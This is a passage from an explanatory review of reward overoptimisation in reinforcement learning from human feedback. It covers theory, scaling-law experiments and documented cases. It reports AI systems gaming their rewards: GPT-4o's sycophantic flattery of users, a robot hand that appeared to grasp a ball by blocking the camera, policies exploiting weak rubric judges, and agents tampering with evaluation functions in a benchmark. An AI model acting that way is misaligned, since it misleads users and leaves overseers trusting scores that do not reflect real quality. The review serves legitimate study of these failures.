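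If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, average true reward instead grows without limit as β approaches zero. In the exact solution, the weight e^(r̂/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the error is independent of the true reward, its factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. If true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average under the optimal policy is 1/β, so it is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

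This requires the errors to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward, but only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error. If those errors vary more than the true reward does, the highest scores go almost entirely to these middling responses. Selecting more strongly for high scores then can't raise the average true reward above 1, even though the reward model is unbiased and scores every response with a true reward above 1 exactly right.

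To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (words or parts of words), and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores for random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

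Sampling rarely produces the highest-scoring strings, so they also searched for them with a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of responses would raise average predicted reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

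If the errors in such models are light-tailed, errors independent of the true reward couldn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. If they do, neither of Kwa and colleagues' main theorems predicts what a KL penalty will achieve.

### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a fixed reward must contain about what people want when an agent optimises it perfectly. It defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a chosen threshold between the values of two baseline outcomes. In the first, a humanoid robot with an untrained policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to maximise an arbitrary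 reward function.

A simple case illustrates their main theorem. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designer must fix the reward function without knowing which outcomes are attainable. The agent knows which are attainable and brings about the one with the highest predicted reward. The designer wants that outcome to be safe at least 90% of the time.

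Imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Since the designer doesn't know which, the reward function must put a safe outcome at the top of most groups. For one group, raising the chance of a safe choice from 0.1% to 90% takes at least

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

This is the KL divergence between the two chances, measured in bits instead of nats. A million groups need at least 8.5 million bits. A person's choice between two given outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons. In the general theorem, too, the required information is at least this kind of divergence divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

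The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Real reward models depend on generalising, and Marklund and colleagues call this assumption a limitation. They extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups, where rewards are the same within each group but independent between groups. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are. They argue that for an agent managing software, similar outcomes would be attainable under the same conditions, so a sufficient plan might still need millions or billions of groups.

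This still excludes learning a principle that applies across groups, such as that an agent shouldn't disable safety checks. A reward model that learned such a principle from a few thousand comparisons could avoid a large class of bad outcomes at once. The claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development therefore seems stronger than the proofs support, because whether it holds depends on how well real reward models generalise.

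Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in the actual environment, then for any positive amount of information there is a reward function, and a level of optimisation, that improves on the harmless baseline. The proof establishes that this level exists but gives no method for finding it. Aouad and colleagues use a similar model to bound how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. Neither Goldilocks' Law nor Marklund and colleagues' theorem on catastrophe covers rewards that people keep correcting during training, as in the Atari experiments with continuing feedback.

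### Worst cases and typical training

Most of these theorems prove that a failure is possible, which is arguably weak evidence about ordinary training. A reward counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if no algorithm ever reaches those policies. The theorem on average error allows the reward model's mistakes to be wherever they do the most harm. Kwa and colleagues' construction needs a policy that finds responses with a probability of 10^−18, which no algorithm that learns from samples would encounter by chance. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

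Optimisation steers the policy towards overrated responses, so the objection is weaker than it would be for a system that behaved at random. A worst case for the data can therefore be where the policy is likely to end up, as D was. The theorems show that high accuracy on a fixed data set doesn't guarantee safety under every amount of optimisation, but they don't determine how often safety would fail despite high accuracy.

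Karwowski and colleagues provide some evidence of how often this failure occurs outside deliberately chosen worst cases. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions, and drew random pairs of reward functions. They used one as the true reward and mixed the two in different proportions to get predicted rewards at various distances from it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure includes even very small drops, and none of the rewards came from human comparisons.

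The nearest comparison for learned rewards is the Atari experiment with frozen reward models, where agents did much worse in three of nine games. The failure rate in language models depends on what errors their reward models make and how hard developers optimise against them, and neither follows from the theorems.

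## How true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues

Only experiments can show when a language model's true reward starts to fall. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised summarisation policies against one reward model to varying degrees, then asked people to compare their summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

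That experiment showed the rise and fall but gave no formula for it. Gao and colleagues found one in 2022, and later studies have used both their formula and their experimental design.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring small differences in quality at many levels of optimisation requires many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They labelled the response with the higher gold score in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They also scored the optimised policies with the gold model, so they knew the gold reward at every stage.

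The smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experimenters left out two even smaller ones, which did hardly better than chance. In most runs the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The experimenters optimised it with best-of-n and PPO. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty, because in their tests the penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

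One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a predicted reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a predicted reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole, with a predicted reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward changes erratically on a single prompt, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

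### What best-of-n costs in nats

To plot best-of-n and PPO on the same axis, Gao and colleagues measured both by their KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they used the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the proportion of the reference policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single response from that policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density under best-of-n, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

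Best-of-10 costs 1.4 nats, best-of-1,000 costs 5.9 and best-of-60,000 costs 10.0. For large n, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that each response is very unlikely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The paper also shows that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long responses but less so for answers as short as "A sponge", which may turn up many times in a large sample.

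### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold reward R if d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted to the measurements, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The α term describes the rise, and the β term describes the loss, which grows faster and eventually overtakes the rise.

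For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold reward there is β exp(α/β − 1). The curve returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

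To illustrate the curves with invented coefficients, let α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |

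With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 0.80, when d = 2. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at 0.90, when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 (20 nats), then declines slowly and is still 0.67 at 64 nats.

In the table, going from the peak to a loss of 0.2 takes 150 times as many samples, so a developer who uses best-of-n may never notice a fall. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, further training steps keep increasing the divergence.

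Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. They kept it because an alternative with a finite slope made much worse predictions at large distances. They found both formulas by trial and error, without deriving either from a theory of how reward models fail.

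Predicted reward was harder to describe, and none of the formulas tried fitted it well. At larger distances, though, it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between predicted and gold reward keeps widening after gold reward peaks.

### Larger reward models, more comparisons, larger policies

With the policy and the data held constant, a larger reward model gave a higher peak. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for reward models of all sizes, and only β fell as they grew. A small fall in β has a large effect because the peak depends on it exponentially. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

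More comparisons also raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. With 2,000, the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, close to the 0.693 (ln 2) that guessing gives. With 8,000, it fell to 0.655. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, so the reward models needed new comparisons. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past the 2,000 threshold. That contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be peculiar to their set-up.

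They had also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how much of that loss was due to model size or to training data. They found only weak evidence for this. Such a rule would be useful because a developer can measure the loss before training any policy.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between predicted and gold reward was also nearly the same. These similarities are surprising, because one might expect a more capable policy to find a reward model's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that if optimisation works like a Bayesian update, a larger policy may simply be a more accurate prior.

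They tested only two policies, both small by current standards. Of the Qwen2.5 policies trained on a process reward model, the larger one collapsed much sooner. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but those experiments measured training in iterations, and two policies can move different distances in the same number of iterations.

### Why KL divergence can't compare algorithms

In the invented example, true reward peaks at 4 nats with best-of-n and at 20 with reinforcement learning. The real curves differed in the same direction, but this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning optimises less effectively or is safer.

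Best-of-n picks from the reference policy's own responses, so its divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO makes small changes to the policy that accumulate from step to step, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose the reference policy begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and the trained policy begins all of them that way. This change adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, even if it affects neither the predicted nor the true reward. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can instead raise its predicted reward greatly with almost no divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for following one algorithm but shouldn't be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimised.

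When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same predicted reward, which both methods maximise, their gold rewards agreed more closely but not completely. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in predicted reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. A developer who knows what divergence is safe for best-of-n therefore still knows little about how far PPO can safely go.

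### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of the gold reward, they used a win rate, which was how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than those in the data set.

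IPO and SLiC are related to DPO but use different losses. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, and SLiC stops widening that gap once it is large enough. In experiments with all three methods, a weaker penalty let the policy move further from the reference policy, and the win rate first rose and then fell. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model's held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

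Under the weaker penalties, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the data and then fell. Each policy was still seeing its comparisons for the first time, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the fall.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which describes best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The measurements support the finding that true reward rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

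DPO has no separate reward model to score unfamiliar responses, so the fall needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the first two responses, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives those responses 50% each therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third response 98%.

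To test whether training favours sequences that are absent from the data, the researchers built a small artificial task, a tree of possible action sequences, and trained a policy on a single comparison. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to such sequences, and the preferred sequence often became less likely. Repeated runs of DPO gave noticeably different results, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well.

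Accuracy, meaning how often the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs correctly, again predicted the win rate poorly. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but only because the larger models did better at both.

### How much reward the comparisons can support

The 2022 curves show how gold reward depends on KL divergence, but they don't give a clear rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

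They derive this from a simplified model. It has a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards. Any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference policy then gains at most

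σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and raising its average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²). With a KL divergence of at most K nats, the average reward can therefore rise by at most σ√(2K), which is four standard deviations when K = 8.

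The limit from M holds no matter how far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. Even a developer who knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N), and setting N = 2pM gives the second limit, apart from the added 1.

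Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so 300,000 comparisons give a complete ranking of 774 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which keeps its divergence within K. If raters make errors, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won. For large budgets and a fixed p, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

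The limit from K accounts for the first part of the curves Gao and colleagues measured, where gold reward rises roughly in proportion to d, but not for the later fall. The formula levels off once K exceeds the logarithm because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons, and a reward model that overrates bad responses can do much worse.

#### The experiment with 300,000 comparisons

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label responses by a small Qwen3 language model. They had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested each one on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every M, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any amount of optimisation achieved.

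They optimised with best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights sampled responses by the exact solution for a KL penalty. In some runs they also added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The table gives R² for four of the ten settings, where R² is the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each type of curve accounts for.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
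|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The abstract's claim of a fit between 97% and 99% applies only to exact labels; with noisy labels the range is 94.7% to 96.3%. The experiment provides strong evidence that each additional comparison helps less than the last, since curves proportional to M or √M fit badly in every case. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is weaker. The two fit almost equally well for the smallest reward model, and the plain logarithm fits slightly better when that model's labels are noisy. Each fit uses only ten reward models. More comparisons also always meant more prompts,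 so the experiment can't show which of the two produced the improvement.

Under this law, the ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6 and √log M from 2.83 to 3.55, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. The exact figure also depends on the constant in the fitted curves and, in the theorem, on p. Extra data helps more when p is small. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt, the same increase in M raises the upper limit by about 45%.

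#### Setting the divergence budget

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to set K at about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, adds 0.7 nats to K, and a hundredfold increase adds 4.6. For best-of-n, n should therefore grow roughly in proportion to M.

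It is less clear how the advice applies to PPO. The experiment only selected and reweighted responses that the reference policy had already produced, without training a policy. PPO diverges further from the reference policy for the same improvement, so a divergence budget that suits best-of-n would probably stop it too early. Aouad and colleagues leave both policy training and human preferences to future work.

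### What a gold reward model can't measure

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why researchers usually make the gold reward model much larger than the ones they train on its labels. The size difference imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But the gold model is still a neural network trained in much the same way as the smaller ones, and it may share some of their faults.

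If the learned and gold reward models both overrate long answers, for example, a policy that pads its answers raises both the predicted reward and the gold reward. The padding then looks like a real improvement in the experiment, and the gold reward starts to fall later than people's approval would. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models could prevent their results from applying to real training. They consider the main limitation to be that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Such a mismatch can arise because raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they intended.

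A gold model can also be too consistent to reproduce the fall in true reward. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human and artificial raters. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters and collected human judgements on 10,000 pairs of its responses. When people supplied the training labels and also judged the results, the win rate rose and then fell as predicted reward increased. When GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate did not fall. Best-of-1,024 then scored much higher than PPO, although people had preferred PPO's responses.

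GPT-4's labels matched the majority human judgement about as often as another person's did, but they were much more consistent. A single label differed from the majority of three 35% of the time for humans and 10% of the time for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues then built a pool of 13 simulated raters with different prompts and underlying models, and flipped a quarter of their labels at random. With this pool, the win rate rose and then fell, as it had with people. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit sooner.

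Label noise can't fully explain the decline, because the gold reward still fell in the 2022 experiments, where the labels had no noise. However, many of the reward models in those experiments were tiny and may have made many errors even with perfect labels. A developer who trains a large reward model on labels from one consistent language model could see no decline in such a test, but then see one when people judge the policy.

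## Documented cases in language models and robots

A company that trains a public chatbot has no gold reward model for detecting when true reward starts to fall, so it finds out when users complain or its staff notice something odd. OpenAI has published accounts of two such failures in ChatGPT. Neither includes an experiment that isolates the reward as the cause, but researchers have run such experiments with language-model judges and with robots.

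### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned the ratings into a reward, but the signal probably came from a model that predicts ratings, because the responses written during training are new and no user has rated them.

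The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have increased sycophancy by weakening the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the combined score by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so optimisation pushes the policy toward flattery.

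OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Its evaluations on fixed data sets generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

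The trial with users was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that the new reward signal was based on. A policy that had learned to get approval would do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI noticed the behaviour within two days of the release, from early usage and users' reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it, but doesn't measure whether the advice worked out.

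The reward is a plausible cause, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs-up signal to measure its contribution, and it reported no such comparison in either statement.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

A less serious case is better documented. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

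The company didn't find this alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more. It then found that they were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so on average its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

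An instruction to be playful could account for some of that. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared responses that contained the creature words with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. If the words had no effect on the reward, the figure should have been near 50%. It is a share of data sets, so it doesn't measure how much the words raised the score.

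OpenAI calls this a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether it was a learned model. A hand-written rule could hardly judge playfulness, so a model probably produced the scores. It might have been a reward model fitted to comparisons or a general language model following written instructions.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting in two ways, the first within a single training run. OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a change to its parameters can affect both.

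The second way was through data, because developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward makes a model mention goblins more often, more of those examples mention them, and the next model learns to do the same. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause.

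This is a stronger case than GPT-4o because the audit of the scores shows that a specific reward favoured the behaviour that became more common. However, OpenAI doesn't report an experiment in which it trained a model without the Nerdy reward and counted how often that model mentioned goblins. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but they would have fallen whatever the reward's effect, because that personality had produced most of them.

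Checking individual responses would probably not have caught the problem early. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. The problem was the repetition across many conversations, which a reward that scores one response at a time doesn't measure. A careful human rater who saw each response separately could also miss it.

### When the labels are wrong

A reward model can overrate a behaviour because it mispredicts people's judgements, or because it accurately predicts judgements that are mistaken.

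In a well-known case from 2017, human raters misjudged what a simulated robot hand was doing. Researchers were using the raters' comparisons to train the hand to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The raters saw the clips from that one angle and approved. A reward model that gave these clips high scores was accurately reproducing its training labels.

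The Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models received high reward from those models for playing badly. Anyone who looked at the game score would have judged their play to be bad.

Showing the behaviour to the raters can distinguish a reward model's error from the raters' own. If they reject the behaviour, the error is in the reward model, and their new judgements can help to correct it. If they approve, more judgements of the same kind make the reward model more confident in the wrong score. Adding raters doesn't help either if they all watch through the same camera. The usual statistical model of rater error assumes that mistakes are random, but theirs aren't, so they don't average out.

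Most of the Atari runs avoided this problem, because their comparisons came from a program that read the game score.

The GPT-4o update is probably the same kind of case as the robot hand. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. If so, even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up ratings would have rewarded some sycophancy. The goblin case is harder to classify because OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creature words. People who judged the personality may have liked those words, or a model may have generalised from a few examples.

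### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model to judge responses instead of a reward model fitted to human comparisons. For open-ended questions, the judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. It marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies in this way on medical and scientific questions. Among the four main runs, those in the same field differed only in the judge, which was either a weak model or a strong one. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same responses against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

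With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly accepted since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge tended to accept a criterion with several parts when the response covered only some of them, or to credit a claim that the response had only implied. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

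A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were also incomplete. On the medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's responses for 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original policy's responses for 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include, and under 9% to errors and faults it should avoid. The trained policies wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones.

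The Atari agents and the robot hand differed in a similar way. The weak judge misapplied the rubric, while the strong judge mostly applied it correctly and still rewarded worse answers. Because only the judge differed between runs, the experiment is fairly good evidence that the weak judge's errors caused the first problem. But it has only one training run for each setting, and the panel consists of language models, which may share some of the judges' faults. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also trained policies on medical and scientific rubrics and found that they learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses.

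A judge can have weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes accept answers with no real content as correct. For each type of empty answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main training runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the type with the highest product. Ranking the types by the judge's error rate alone identified the right one in only six.

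The result fits the earlier example of response D, which an algorithm can't reinforce until it has sampled it. However, such answers were so rare in the original policy that Lyu and colleagues had to make them more common by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Without this step, the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

Agents also exploit hand-written tests. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models had exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%, and the available shortcuts included tampering with evaluation functions. The safety company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in a broader set of 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

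### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The most thorough evidence that a learned reward caused a specific failure comes from robotics. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested visual reward models, which use camera images to score how well a robot has followed an instruction. In the main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not complete the task and pulled the upper drawer at least 2 cm further out.

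The policy had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. The researchers then trained it with PPO on scores from Robometer, a public reward model that they kept frozen. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in the same way on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They did five runs with each reward and tested the resulting policies on a fixed set of 512 starting situations. They also tested three policies from each group on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per reward.

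| | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Training on the true measurement also improved success, but did not clearly change how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. Since the runs differed only in their reward, the reward must have caused the difference. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result, and so did a second reward model, RoboReward-8B. The real robot showed the same pattern, though the estimate is less precise. The gap between the two rewards was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval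 from 4 to 25.

In the experiments with gold reward models, overoptimisation showed up as a fall in true reward. Here the success rate rose throughout, so a developer who tracked only that rate would not have noticed a problem.

#### How average accuracy hid the error

Robometer also looked accurate. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But this average mixes two kinds of comparison. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above these 91.4% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-drawer failures, and there the figure was 53.9%, hardly better than chance. Weighting each figure by its share of the failures gives

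(352/424) × 91.4% + (72/424) × 53.9% = 85%

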